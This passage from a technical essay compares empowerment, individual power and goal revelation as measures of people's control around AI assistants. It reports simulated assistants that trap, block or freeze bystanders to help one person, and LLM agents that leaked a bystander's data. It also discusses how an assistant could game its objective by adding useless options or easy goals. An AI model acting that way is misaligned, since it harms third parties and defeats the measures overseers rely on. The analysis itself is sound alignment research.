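The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. If the bystander could gain up to 0.12 bits per step from the assistant's other behaviour, the theorem would no longer apply, but her actual gain might be much smaller and she might still lose overall. Because δ_B is a minimum, a single mild tradeoff action can bring it close to zero. Counting only severe actions raises δ_B but lowers η. The theorem is most useful for identifying what to measure after an assistant has harmed someone.

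### Disempower-Grid

Experiments can test whether training produces such assistants. Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated rooms with walls, movable boxes, a beneficiary, a bystander and an assistant. In the later paper, the rooms are five cells by five. Each person earns a reward for reaching their own goal, and neither reward depends on the other person's, so any conflict comes from the space they share.

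The experiments give the assistant one of four levels of ability. At the first two, it has a body and walks around the grid. It can only push the boxes next to it at the first level, and can also pull them at the second. At the third, it has no body and can move any box on the grid to a neighbouring empty cell. At the fourth, it can also freeze a person in place.

Yang and colleagues also varied the assistant's objective. One assistant maximized the beneficiary's empowerment and had no information about anyone's goal, while the other tried to help the beneficiary reach their goal. The researchers treat this second objective as goal inference, but the assistant observes the goal directly, so it never makes the wrong guesses that hampered the goal-inferring robots of Du and colleagues.

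The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander, at the capability levels with the least and the most harm.

| Assistant's objective | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary's empowerment | 27% | 56% |
| Beneficiary's goal | 49% | 96% |

The gap between 27% and 96% is too wide to be due to chance in drawing the 400 layouts. Yang and colleagues conclude that the harm depends strongly on the assistant's objective and capability, not just on the layout.

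The objective that ignores options did more damage at both ends of the range. An assistant whose only goal is to get one person to one cell has no reason to avoid filling the rest of the room with boxes. An assistant that empowers the beneficiary has some reason to keep the room open, because the beneficiary might go anywhere, and this also benefits a bystander in the room. This explanation is an inference from the objectives, but it fits the change of title. The first title attributed the problem to empowerment, while the second attributes it to assisting one person.

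The percentages depend on how the program draws its layouts. It places walls at random, starts the beneficiary in a spot with few open neighbours, and puts boxes beside that spot. It keeps the other boxes off the bystander's shortest route and rejects any layout where she can't reach her goal. So in every layout the beneficiary has a lot to gain and the bystander has a clear route to lose. Many homes aren't like that, so 27% and 96% aren't estimates of the chance that a household robot will harm a bystander. The percentages also measure only how often a bystander lost control, not how much she lost.

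### Four ways to take control from someone

Yang and colleagues describe four mechanisms. The assistant sometimes stood on the bystander's goal, created a bottleneck by pushing a box into a passage she needed, or left her trapped when it could have let her out. At the highest level of capability, it froze her.

These harms look different when measured by empowerment. An assistant that occupies the bystander's goal makes her trip pointless but removes only one cell she could reach, so the measured loss is small. A box in the only exit from a corridor may not be on her route, but it can cut her off from most of the cells she could have reached.

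In one example from the first version, the beneficiary started in a corner behind boxes. The assistant freed them and pushed a box to the right into the hallway, trapping the bystander. The beneficiary would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside. The assistant could also have pulled the box back, but it never did.

Freezing is harder to excuse than moving a box, which can free somebody, because freezing a person can only stop them. In the first version, a freeze lasted four steps. The assistant used it more as training went on, although its only objective was the beneficiary's empowerment. The more it froze the bystander, the more empowerment the beneficiary had and the less the bystander had.

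A small calculation suggests why freezing the bystander can increase the beneficiary's empowerment. Suppose the beneficiary can step into an empty cell or stay put, and the bystander stands on the other side of that cell. If the bystander picks one of five moves at random, she enters the cell one time in five, which blocks the beneficiary's step. If the beneficiary chooses each option half the time, the beneficiary's effective empowerment is then 0.61 bits. Freezing the bystander makes the step reliable and raises the figure to one bit.

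The two objectives reward freezing the bystander in different situations. The estimate of the beneficiary's empowerment treats the bystander as a random walker, so she adds noise whenever she is close, even if she is about to walk away. An assistant that works toward a known goal gains from freezing her only when her planned route would get in the beneficiary's way. Freezing can therefore be common under one objective and rare under the other, even in the same layouts. Neither objective penalizes freezing, so it can also persist where it doesn't help the beneficiary.

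More capable assistants did not always do more harm, because each new ability adds harmless options as well as harmful ones. In the first version, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the beneficiary less than one that could do both, and hurt the bystander about as much. An assistant that can pull can undo a bad push. An assistant without a body can move boxes that a walking one couldn't reach, which gives it more ways to block a bystander but also more harmless ways to free the beneficiary. It also can't block anyone by standing in the way.

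### The choice of reference policy

All of these results use random action as the reference policy, and in some cases another reference would reverse the verdict.

Suppose the bystander lives in the nine-cell flat, where she has 3.17 bits of empowerment when the doorway is clear and 1.58 bits when a trolley blocks it. If the trolley starts in the doorway, an idle assistant never moves it, a random assistant knocks it aside by chance and leaves the doorway clear for half of the episode, and the trained assistant, while serving the beneficiary, leaves the doorway clear for a quarter of the episode. If the doorway starts clear, the idle assistant leaves it clear, the random one blocks it for 40% of the episode, and the trained one blocks it for 20%.

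| Bystander's average empowerment, in bits | Idle | Random | Trained | Trained against idle | Trained against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley starts in the doorway | 1.58 | 2.38 | 1.98 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Doorway starts clear | 3.17 | 2.54 | 2.85 | −0.32 | +0.32 |

In the first row, the trained assistant leaves the bystander with less empowerment than a random assistant would, but more than she would have without it. In the second row, it leaves her with less than an idle assistant would, but more than a random one would. The layouts in Disempower-Grid resemble the second row more, since the bystander starts with a clear route. Using a random assistant as the reference may therefore hide some of the harm in those layouts, while it adds apparent harm in cases where the trained assistant merely left the bystander trapped.

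Someone deciding whether to let an assistant into a home should compare it with the home without one, or with the old assistant if it is a replacement. Few people would choose between a trained assistant and a random one. Random action is a natural reference during training because an assistant acts roughly at random before it has learned anything. The first version used this reference explicitly by comparing the last five rounds of training with the first five.

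The most demanding reference would be the assistant that is best for the bystander. Any assistant that helped her less would then count as harming her, even one that ignored her completely. That may be right for a carer with two patients, but it seems too strict for a scheduling assistant, which nobody expects to improve other people's calendars.

A loss is better evidence when it appears in comparisons with both an idle assistant and a random one than when it appears in only one of them. The loss from the box in the hallway probably appears in both, because an idle assistant would never have pushed the box there.

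### What the estimate leaves out

A horizon of three steps misses any obstacle further away. If the bystander is at the end of a dead-end corridor and the assistant pushes a box into its mouth, four cells away, she can't get out. Her estimated empowerment doesn't change, though, because she couldn't have reached the mouth in three steps anyway. The estimate falls only when she comes within three steps of the box. This matters less on a five-by-five grid than it would in a building, where an assistant could lock a distant door.

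The simulation also ignores the assistant's learned behaviour, because it draws the assistant's moves at random along with everyone else's, whereas the definition uses the trained policy. Suppose the assistant has learned to step into a doorway whenever the bystander stands in front of it. Under the trained policy she can't get through, and her effective empowerment over the next step is zero bits. In the simulation the assistant enters the doorway only one time in five, which leaves her 0.61 bits. The simulation can also underestimate her empowerment, for example when the assistant reliably holds a door open for her.

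So the estimate covers where boxes and bodies end up because of the assistant, but mostly misses how the assistant will behave afterward. It works fairly well for a box in a hallway but poorly for a scheduling assistant, whose power over the manager's colleagues lies in what it will do the next time a slot opens. Simulating the trained policy would fix this, but it would require running that policy inside every simulated future.

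Because the program also draws the bystander's moves at random, her habits can't distort the estimate. The colleague who only ever books Tuesday or Wednesday morning kept one bit of effective empowerment while the assistant reserved everything else. An estimate with random moves would have shown her loss.

The simulated bystander doesn't learn, either. Yang and colleagues call the simulated people adaptive because a planner can pick another route when a box blocks the first one, but the planner has no model of the assistant. A real bystander could wait for the assistant to leave or ask it to move the box, in which case the experiments would overstate her loss. She might also give up and stop using the room, a loss the estimate would miss because it assumes she keeps trying moves at random.

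### How the first version compares

In the first version, the assistant that maximized the beneficiary's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts (96%). In the later paper, the same objective caused harm in at most 56% of layouts.

The layouts explain much of the difference. All 110 used one hand-made floor plan with the same walls, boxes and starting positions. They differed only in the positions of the goals and of a key that a person had to collect before entering a goal. The assistant had no information about goals, so it faced nearly the same problem each time, and the 110 results are closer to one result repeated 110 times than to results from 110 different rooms. In the four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box.

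In discussing the first version's limits, Yang and colleagues wrote that disempowerment doesn't happen in every spatial arrangement and needs a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can use at a time. The first version showed that the harm can happen, and the random layouts give some evidence about how often it happens when the beneficiary starts out boxed in.

The first version also had people learn their routes by trial and error alongside a random assistant and then stop learning, whereas the later paper gave them a path planner. The first version tested four objectives, none of which used the beneficiary's goal, and reported statistically significant harm to the bystander under all four in each of its four example rooms. Statistical significance means the harm is unlikely to be due to chance variation between training runs, but it doesn't show that the harm is large or that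 the four rooms are typical.

The first version also counted a layout as harmful if the beneficiary's empowerment rose at all and the bystander's fell at all. If the bystander's empowerment had risen or fallen only by chance, up to half of the layouts could have met that rule. In that floor plan, 106 of 110 layouts met it, far more than chance would explain, so the harm there was real.

According to the conference abstract, extensions empower one person without harming another. But in both papers, adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective reduced the harm to bystanders and left the beneficiary with less reward.

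### Tests with people and language models

Neither version included a human participant or a language model, but assistants built on language models already affect bystanders. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies, selected from 3,470 records, of assistants designed around one user that end up affecting other people. One cause it describes is that the standard format for conversations with these models has a single "user" role, so a program may treat another person's speech as the user's own. In other cases, an assistant reveals stored information to someone who shares the assistant, or draws sensitive conclusions about someone who has never used it.

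Most of these examples concern privacy and authority, and losing privacy needn't reduce what a person can do. Chen and colleagues also accepted studies whose evidence was a conceptual argument, so not all 58 studies measured a harm.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports a retail test in which two customers' details matched the same search. When the search returned the wrong customer first, the agents changed that customer's account and leaked her data. Showing the agents every match made both errors less common. The bystander lost control of her account and data, but the customer being served gained nothing from the mistake. Control therefore wasn't rivalrous here, and a better search helps both customers.

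A traffic experiment comes closer to the case of a shared, limited resource. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. After they added a one-sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other almost empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not settle on one road.

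They then mixed agents with people, in 24 groups with 240 participants in total. People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44, so anyone who had delegated the choice to an agent would, on average, have had a longer trip than the bystanders. These people could see which road was less crowded and take it, while Disempower-Grid's bystanders mostly cannot respond in this way. They also had an empty road available, whereas a colleague whose manager has taken every meeting room has no other room to use.

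The amount of a resource may matter more than how capable the agents competing for it are. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), seven small language models competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. More sophisticated agents improved or worsened the result depending on the ratio of capacity to agents. When the resource was scarce, mixing different models and letting them learn from rewards made overload more likely. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about present assistants, but it fits the finding that a more capable assistant isn't always more harmful.

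Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared people whose AI assistants differed in ability. For a week, 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. In two of four parallel markets, people were randomly assigned an agent running on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results from the market where they had Haiku.

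The experiment is a reason not to rely on asking bystanders what they have lost. The people who lost money could see the prices, and many still didn't notice a disadvantage. The manager's colleagues would see even less, since a meeting slot that the assistant has reserved looks like any other busy slot. The evidence is limited, though, because the experiment involved trading partners rather than bystanders, they lost money rather than control, and Anthropic was studying its own staff and models.

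A method for estimating empowerment from text could reveal a bystander's loss without asking anyone. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a program that converts an agent's written observations and actions into lists of numbers, then estimates the mutual information between actions and later observations. Earlier estimates needed a complete, exact record of the environment's state, as on a grid. The method measures the agent's own control, but the same calculation could apply to a person whose actions leave a written trace. In the manager's office, researchers could log each colleague's booking attempts and their results before and after the assistant arrived. The earlier log would also provide a realistic reference policy, the office as it ran without the assistant. Researchers would need to hold the number of meetings and rooms steady, since a busy month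 could reduce everyone's control even if the assistant had no effect.

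## Choosing between influence and goals attained as the measure of control

Empowerment counts outcomes whether or not anyone wants them. This may only waste effort when an assistant serves one person alone, but when it serves one person at another's expense, the other can lose something useful even as their measured empowerment rises.

Suppose Ben's only options are to leave his flat or stay in, so he has one bit of empowerment. An assistant working for Ana pushes her cabinet against his door and fits his wall with a panel of ten switches that aren't connected to anything. The panel has 1,024 possible settings, so if Ben has time to set all ten switches, his empowerment rises from one bit to ten, even though he can no longer leave.

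The same thing can happen with the meeting rooms. When the assistant reserved six of the eight slots, the colleague's outcomes fell from nine to three. If she can then pick one of four background colours in her calendar program, she has twelve outcomes and 3.58 bits of empowerment, more than the 3.17 she started with.

In both cases everyone's figure rises, so no rivalry appears in the numbers. Adding Ben's empowerment to the assistant's objective might not help him either. The panel takes nothing from Ana, whereas clearing the door would mean finding another place for her cabinet, so the panel is the easier way to raise the score. This is an inference, because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' proof that empowerment can favour useless control covers only one person and a robot, and the bystanders in Yang and colleagues' experiments had no switches to gain.

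Effective empowerment only partly solves the problem. If Ben never touches the panel, his actions carry no information about anything, so the measure captures his loss. But if he flips switches to pass the time, it counts every flip as control.

### Capability to attain a goal

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed counting the goals a person could attain. They revised the derivation the following year in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

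A goal here is a set of states of the world. "The meeting is on Tuesday" covers every state in which the meeting is on Tuesday, whatever colour the calendar is. The assistant doesn't guess which goal a person has. It works with a list of goals she might have and a model of how she would act if she had each one. Her capability to attain goal g from state s is

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g \text{ holds in } s\\ 0 & \text{if the episode has ended without } g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb E\big[C_g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

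where s′ is the next state and γ is a number slightly below 1. The average assumes that she pursues g in her usual, possibly clumsy way, that the assistant follows its own policy, and that other people act as they would on average over the goals they might have. So C is the probability that she would attain the goal, marked down for delay. If γ is 0.99, a goal she is sure to reach in one step has a capability of 0.99, and one she is sure to reach in ten steps has 0.90.

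Heitzig and Potham start from six conditions on C, including that C is 0 only when the goal is out of reach and 1 only when it already holds. Many formulas satisfy all six, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest for pragmatic reasons. Unlike the rewards in POWER, which have no natural unit, C runs from 0 to 1 for everyone.

### Individual power

A person's individual power combines her capabilities for all the goals on the list:

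$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

If a person can attain k goals for certain, their power is log2 k bits. Ben's list of goals might contain "be outside" and "be at home". He has one bit of power with the door but zero with the panel, because then he can attain only one of the two goals.

Unlike the formula for C, this one follows from axioms, up to the value of ζ and the choice of bits as the unit:

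- The names of the goals don't matter, more capability for any goal always means more power, goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect which situation gives more power, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Any measure that meets these conditions adds up some function of C over the goals.
- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This makes the function curve upwards.
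- Delaying every goal equally never changes which of two situations gives more power. This makes the function a power of C, with ζ above 1.
- When a person acts in two environments that don't affect each other, her powers in them add up. This requires the logarithm.

The second axiom, reliability preference, is the easiest to dispute. It ranks a person who attains one goal 90% of the time and another 10% of the time above a person who attains each half the time. Someone who holds the second goal might prefer the even split.

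The measure also differs from empowerment in its reliability preference. Suppose a person has a choice between two certain outcomes, or a choice between two coin tosses, one leading to outcome 1 or 2 and the other to outcome 3 or 4. Each of the four outcomes is a goal she can attain with probability 1/2 by picking the right toss. The table counts only what happens next and ignores delay.

| What she can choose between | Empowerment | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 |
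|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain outcomes | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two tosses with four different outcomes | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Two tosses with the same two outcomes | 0 bits | 0 bits | −1 bit |

With ζ = 2, the sum for the four-outcome case is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so its logarithm is zero. Empowerment stays at one bit because her choice still determines which pair of outcomes is possible.

Individual power isn't always lower than empowerment. The lamp that misfires 11% of the time gives its user half a bit of empowerment but 0.66 bits of individual power with ζ = 2, because she gets the light she wants 89% of the time.

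*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* supports ζ = 2 by symmetry. Suppose there are k possible outcomes. A person who can bring about any of them has log2 k bits. If one outcome is certain whatever she does, she has zero. If the outcome is random and she can't affect it, she has (1 − ζ) log2 k bits. Heitzig and Potham regard the random case as the opposite of the first, because chance determines the outcome instead of her, so they want the score to be −log2 k, which requires ζ = 2.

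The argument has a gap because the paper also requires every state, including the present one, to satisfy at least one goal on the list. The person then always has at least one goal with a capability of 1, so her power can't fall below zero and the mirror-image case can't occur. ζ = 2 is therefore better seen as a convenient setting than as a consequence of the axioms.

### From attaining goals to having influence

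Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through a third, which they call goal revelation. It is the mutual information between a person's goal G and the path of states ξ that follows, or how much an onlooker could learn about what she wanted by watching what happened. They prove that

$$B\;\le\; I(G;\xi)\;\le\; I(A\to\xi)\;\le\;\mathfrak E$$

where B is a floor calculated from individual power, I(A→ξ) is the information her actual actions carry about the path, and 𝔈 is her empowerment.

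The middle inequality holds because her goal can affect the world only through her actions. The difference between its two sides is the influence that her goal doesn't explain, such as the effect of random moves. The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum.

The first inequality uses an onlooker who guesses her goal by checking which goal came true. He is right at least as often as she succeeds. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns his error rate into a limit on how uncertain he can still be, and so into a minimum for what the path reveals. If there are N equally likely goals, the floor is

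$$B=\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1),\qquad e=1-\frac{2^{I(s)}}{N}$$

where e is the largest error rate consistent with her individual power and h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. B never falls below zero.

Suppose she has two possible goals and attains either one 90% of the time, with failures that look the same whichever goal she had. Goal revelation is then 0.9 bits. The floor is 0.53 bits with ζ = 1, but 0.30 bits with the recommended ζ = 2, because squaring the capabilities understates her success.

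The theorem assumes that no two goals can come true on the same path and that none holds at the start, so Heitzig and Potham's requirement that some goal always holds already must be dropped. The paper discloses that Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafted the text, derived the mathematics and wrote the code under one author's direction, and that other AI instances checked the work. The proofs use standard inequalities and are short enough to check by hand.

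Someone checking on a bystander can infer from her having a lot of individual power that she also has some empowerment, but even with a lot of empowerment she may be unable to attain any goal on the list.

### Nine useless bits and a swapped interface

Two constructed cases show how the chain fails in reverse. In one, a robot can connect a person's controls either to four doors, each leading to a room she might want to enter, or to a board of seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. She has three steps.

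| The robot lets her control | Distinguishable paths | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals she can attain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four doors | 13 | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | All four |
| The seven switches | 512 | 9 bits | 0 bits | None |

With the doors open, she can enter one of four rooms at one of three steps, or stay where she is, which gives 13 paths. With the board, she can flip one of seven switches or wait at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 paths. A robot that maximizes her empowerment therefore chooses the board and leaves every door shut. The gap grows with the number of steps. Over 12 steps, the board gives her 36 bits of empowerment and the doors give her 5.6.

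Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built this environment to make the point, but real-world records also contain much similar detail. As they put it, we care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle is. The more finely a system describes its surroundings, the more control over such detail it can offer someone in exchange for control of a door.

In the other case, someone rewires the interface so that pursuing one goal delivers what pursuing another used to deliver. Suppose this swaps the two goals that she attains 90% of the time. The outcome still identifies her goal, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but she now never gets what she wants, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero. Channel capacity doesn't change either, because it depends on whether outcomes are distinguishable, not on which is which.

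The proof assumes that the person's behaviour doesn't change. Someone who notices that two buttons are swapped will soon press the other one, so the result matters most when the interface keeps changing or the person gets few attempts.

When an assistant swaps two people's controls, each may be unable to recover by learning the new arrangement. Suppose an assistant rewires the hall so that Ana's switch controls the lamp in Ben's room and his controls the lamp in hers. If the recorded state includes both lamps, each person has one bit of empowerment both before and after the swap. But if each cares only about the light in their own room, and the other presses the switch half the time, each person's individual power falls from one bit to −1. They could phone each other and agree on signals, but neither can fix the problem alone.

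### How often the measures disagree

To compare the measures in environments not designed as traps, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. In each state a person chooses one of eight actions, which leads to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Every outcome is a goal, and she always picks the action most likely to reach the goal she has. They used ζ = 1.

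The chain is guaranteed to hold, and it did in all 50,000 states. States averaged 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation, and a floor of 0.274. The same state scored highest on empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and on goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. The floor rises with individual power, so the state with the highest floor is also the one with the most individual power.

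This agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip suggests, because two random choices among 50 states would match only 2% of the time. Where the measures disagreed, the states they selected tended to be nearly equal. The state with the highest floor ranked, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

The set-up also favours agreement between the two measures, because every outcome is something the person might want, so there are no useless switches, and the outcomes have not been swapped around. Agreement still weakened as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew. The choice of measure may matter little in a small, well-described environment, but a great deal in one that records many things nobody cares about.

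In Heitzig and Potham's experiment, a simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside for a person whose goal it didn't know, in all five training runs. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would have reason to do the same, because opening a door also raises empowerment. The experiment therefore can't settle whether influence or goals attained is the better measure of control.

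### Too many options

The measures differ most clearly for people who make mistakes. Empowerment assumes that a person uses her options perfectly, so an extra option never lowers it, whereas individual power depends on what she would probably do.

Suppose a person chooses from k options, each of which attains a different goal, and is nine times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular wrong one. Her chance of picking the option she wants is 9/(9 + k − 1), which falls as k grows.

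| Options on the menu | Chance she picks the right one | Empowerment | Individual power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1 bit | 0.70 bits |
| 4 | 75% | 2 bits | 1.17 bits |
| 8 | 56% | 3 bits | 1.34 bits |
| 16 | 38% | 4 bits | 1.17 bits |
| 64 | 13% | 6 bits | 0 bits |

In general, Heitzig and Potham write the ratio as e^β, where β measures how consistently she picks what she wants. Individual power is highest at

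$$k^*\approx\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

which is eight options here. They conclude that an assistant with their objective would avoid overwhelming people, while one that maximizes empowerment would offer as many options as it could.

The result depends on the reliability preference ζ. With ζ = 1, individual power keeps rising as the menu grows, towards 3.17 bits in this example. The result also assumes that wrong choices are spread evenly over the whole menu. Errors in a well-organized calendar aren't spread that way, since someone looking for a Tuesday slot is unlikely to click on a Friday by accident.

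The same allowance for error makes their assistant ask for confirmation. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, her capability to get what she wants is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, her capability rises to 0.96, and a second confirmation lowers it slightly because of the delay. An assistant that maximizes empowerment has no reason to ask for confirmation.

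When control is rivalrous, however, the menu result can make a loss count as a gain. Suppose a colleague has 16 slots to choose from, and the assistant reserves eight of them for the manager. The colleague's empowerment falls from four bits to three, but her individual power rises from 1.17 bits to 1.34. Her chance of getting the slot she wants rises from 38% to 56% if it is one of the eight remaining, and falls from 38% to zero if it is one of the others. An assistant with this objective could take half of a fallible person's options, give them to someone else, and record a gain for both.

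### What each measure has to know

The main argument for empowerment is that it needs no list of goals and no model of how the person behaves, though it still needs assumptions about everyone else. Heitzig and Potham avoid guessing people's actual goals because goals change and behaviour doesn't reveal them reliably. A defender of empowerment can raise the same doubt about a list of possible goals, since the list may leave out something a person will want next year.

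Such an omission also hides losses. If nobody put "be outside" on Ben's list, blocking his door doesn't reduce his individual power at all. Empowerment would have reflected the loss, at least until the switches arrived.

In practice, though, an estimate of empowerment often depends on a similar judgement. Yang and colleagues recorded only the cell where a bystander ended up, so adding a panel of switches to their grid would not have raised her empowerment score. Their choice of what to record partly served as a goal list, because it treated position as the only thing that matters.

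Individual power depends on both the list of goals and the model of the person, and an error in either can change the result. The list can have a large effect. Suppose Ben can sit in any of seven chairs at home or go outside, and the list has one entry for each chair and one for outside. Blocking the door reduces the goals he can reach from eight to seven, a loss of 0.19 bits. If the list instead names eight places he might go outside, blocking the door reduces them from 15 to seven, a loss of 1.10 bits.

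An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges this distortion and suggests avoiding it by making every possible state of the world a goal. Nobody then has to write a list. But every setting of Ben's ten switches also becomes a goal, and the panel is worth about ten bits again. Heitzig and Potham's earlier version advised against using single states as goals, partly because such a list behaves badly when someone refines the model of the world.

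The model of the person matters for a similar reason. If it is built from records of a colleague who never tried to book a Friday, it may predict that she would fail to book one even if she wanted to. Taking away her Fridays then appears to reduce her control only slightly.

An assistant might also exploit the list, because every goal on it counts equally and adding easy goals raises measured power. If the assistant maintains the list, it could add "the third switch is up" and nine similar entries, and exchanging a door for a panel would then score well under this measure too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximizing this kind of objective can game the choice of goals, and they leave the problem and a proposed repair to a companion paper. They don't claim that any of the three quantities is a safe objective on its own.

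They do suggest a way to monitor people's control with logs. It needs two figures: P, how often people attain the goal they were pursuing, and K, how many of the N listed goals come true in a typical period, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. If people's goals had no effect on what happened, P would equal K/N. The further P is from K/N, the more the outcomes must reveal about people's goals:

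$$I(G;\xi)\;\ge\;P\log_2\frac{P}{K/N}+(1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-K/N}$$

Suppose the manager's colleagues each want one of eight slots every week and always end up with some slot, so K is 1 and K/N is 12.5%. If they got the slot they wanted 90% of the time before the assistant arrived and 25% of the time afterward, the bound falls from 2.25 bits to 0.08. The bound would also be above zero if they never got the slot they wanted, because consistent failure is also informative, so whoever reads the logs has to check that the success rate P is above K/N. Somebody also has to record what each colleague wanted, and the colleagues' answers may change once they learn that most slots are gone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training an assistant on this figure, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement.

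Even with a good list, individual power is a total, so a gain on one goal can offset a loss on another. If Ben loses "be outside" and gains the use of two more chairs that were on his list from the start, his power goes up, even though leaving home matters more to him than a chair. Comparing his capabilities one goal at a time would show that "be outside" fell from 1 to 0, whatever else he gained. That comparison requires the list and the model of Ben but no value for ζ. Somebody still has to decide whether the chairs are fair compensation.

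## Weighing beneficiaries whose control conflicts

Ben lost his front door and gained two chairs, and somebody had to decide whether that was a fair exchange. The decision is harder when one person loses the door and another gets the chairs, because neither of them can judge the trade from both sides. Even with a good measure of each person's control, an assistant that serves several people needs a rule for combining the figures. Four rules are worth comparing:

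- Serve one person: maximize that person's control and leave everyone else out.
- Maximize summed empowerment, so that a bit counts the same whoever gains it.
- Maximize an inequality-averse total, in which a bit counts for more when it goes to someone who has little control.
- Maximize one person's control on condition that nobody else's falls below a baseline.

In the example of the cabinet and the two flats, an assistant that follows any of the last three rules will push the cabinet into the empty corner, whereas one that serves one person may block the other's door. If there is no corner and the cabinet must block one of the doors, the assistant that serves one person moves it to the other person's door. The fourth rule forbids that move if the baseline is today's control. The sum is 4.75 bits whichever door the cabinet blocks, so it doesn't help the assistant choose, and neither does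 the inequality-averse total.

### One blind and two people

The rules also give different answers when people share an outcome that cannot be split. Suppose an assistant sets the blind in an office that Ana and Ben share. Every morning, Ana and Ben independently ask for the blind to be up or down, and each asks for up half the time. The assistant follows Ana's request with probability p and Ben's otherwise, and neither learns whom it followed. None of the papers uses this example, and its figures come from direct calculation.

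Ana gets the position she asked for whenever the assistant follows her, and also half the time when it follows Ben, because he often happens to want the same thing. So the blind matches her request on (1 + p)/2 of mornings, and the mutual information between her request and the blind is

$$I(A;S)=1-h\!\left(\frac{1-p}{2}\right)$$

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, as before. Ben's figure is the same with 1 − p in place of p. As long as the other person asks for up half the time, no different habit of asking would give either of them more, so effective empowerment equals empowerment here.

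| Chance that the assistant follows Ana | Ana's bits | Ben's bits | Sum, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

An assistant that serves Ana sets p to 1. An assistant that maximizes the sum also gives one person full control, though it has no reason to pick Ana over Ben. Sharing lowers the sum because a person's control over the blind grows slowly at first and then quickly as the assistant follows them on more mornings. Going from no mornings to a quarter of them adds 0.05 bits, while going from three-quarters to all of them adds 0.54.

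Changing the weights doesn't fix this. Yang and colleagues mention but don't study an objective that adds λ times the bystander's empowerment to the user's. In this example, the best choice under that objective is to follow Ana every time if Ben's bits count for less than hers, and Ben every time if they count for more. No value of λ makes sharing the best choice, because both people's curves bend upwards and any weighted sum of them is highest at one end.

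The result changes if the assistant tells both people whom it followed. Ana then has p bits and Ben has 1 − p, so the sum is one bit at every p, and an assistant that maximizes the sum has no reason to prefer one p over another. The announcement can come after the blind has moved. At p = 0.5, each person still gets the position they asked for on 75% of mornings, but their measured control rises from 0.19 bits to 0.5, because each now knows on which mornings their request determined the blind's position.

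### The inequality-averse total on the same blind

The inequality-averse total comes from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_i 2^{-\xi I_i}$$

Here I_i is person i's power in bits, and ξ is a positive number that sets how much extra weight the total gives to people with little power. Each person adds a term that shrinks as their power grows, so the people with the least power have the most effect on P. With one person and ξ = 1, P equals that person's power.

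Heitzig and Potham designed P for individual power, but we can first apply it to the mutual-information figures in the table. At ξ = 1, P is −0.58 when the assistant always follows Ana and −0.81 when it follows each person half the time, so an assistant that maximizes P would still give one person full control. Equal sharing becomes better only when ξ exceeds about 5.1. If people learn whom the assistant followed, equal sharing is best at every ξ, because P is then higher when each person has half a bit than when one has a full bit and the other has none.

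The figures for individual power look very different. Suppose each person's list of goals contains "the blind is up", "the blind is down" and the present state of the office, which already holds. With ζ = 2 and no discount for delay, a person whom the assistant follows with probability q has

$$I=\log_2\!\left(1+2\left(\frac{1+q}{2}\right)^{2}\right)$$

| Chance that the assistant follows Ana | Ana's power | Ben's power | Sum, before rounding | P at ξ = 1 |
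|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 bits | 0.58 bits | 2.170 | 0 |
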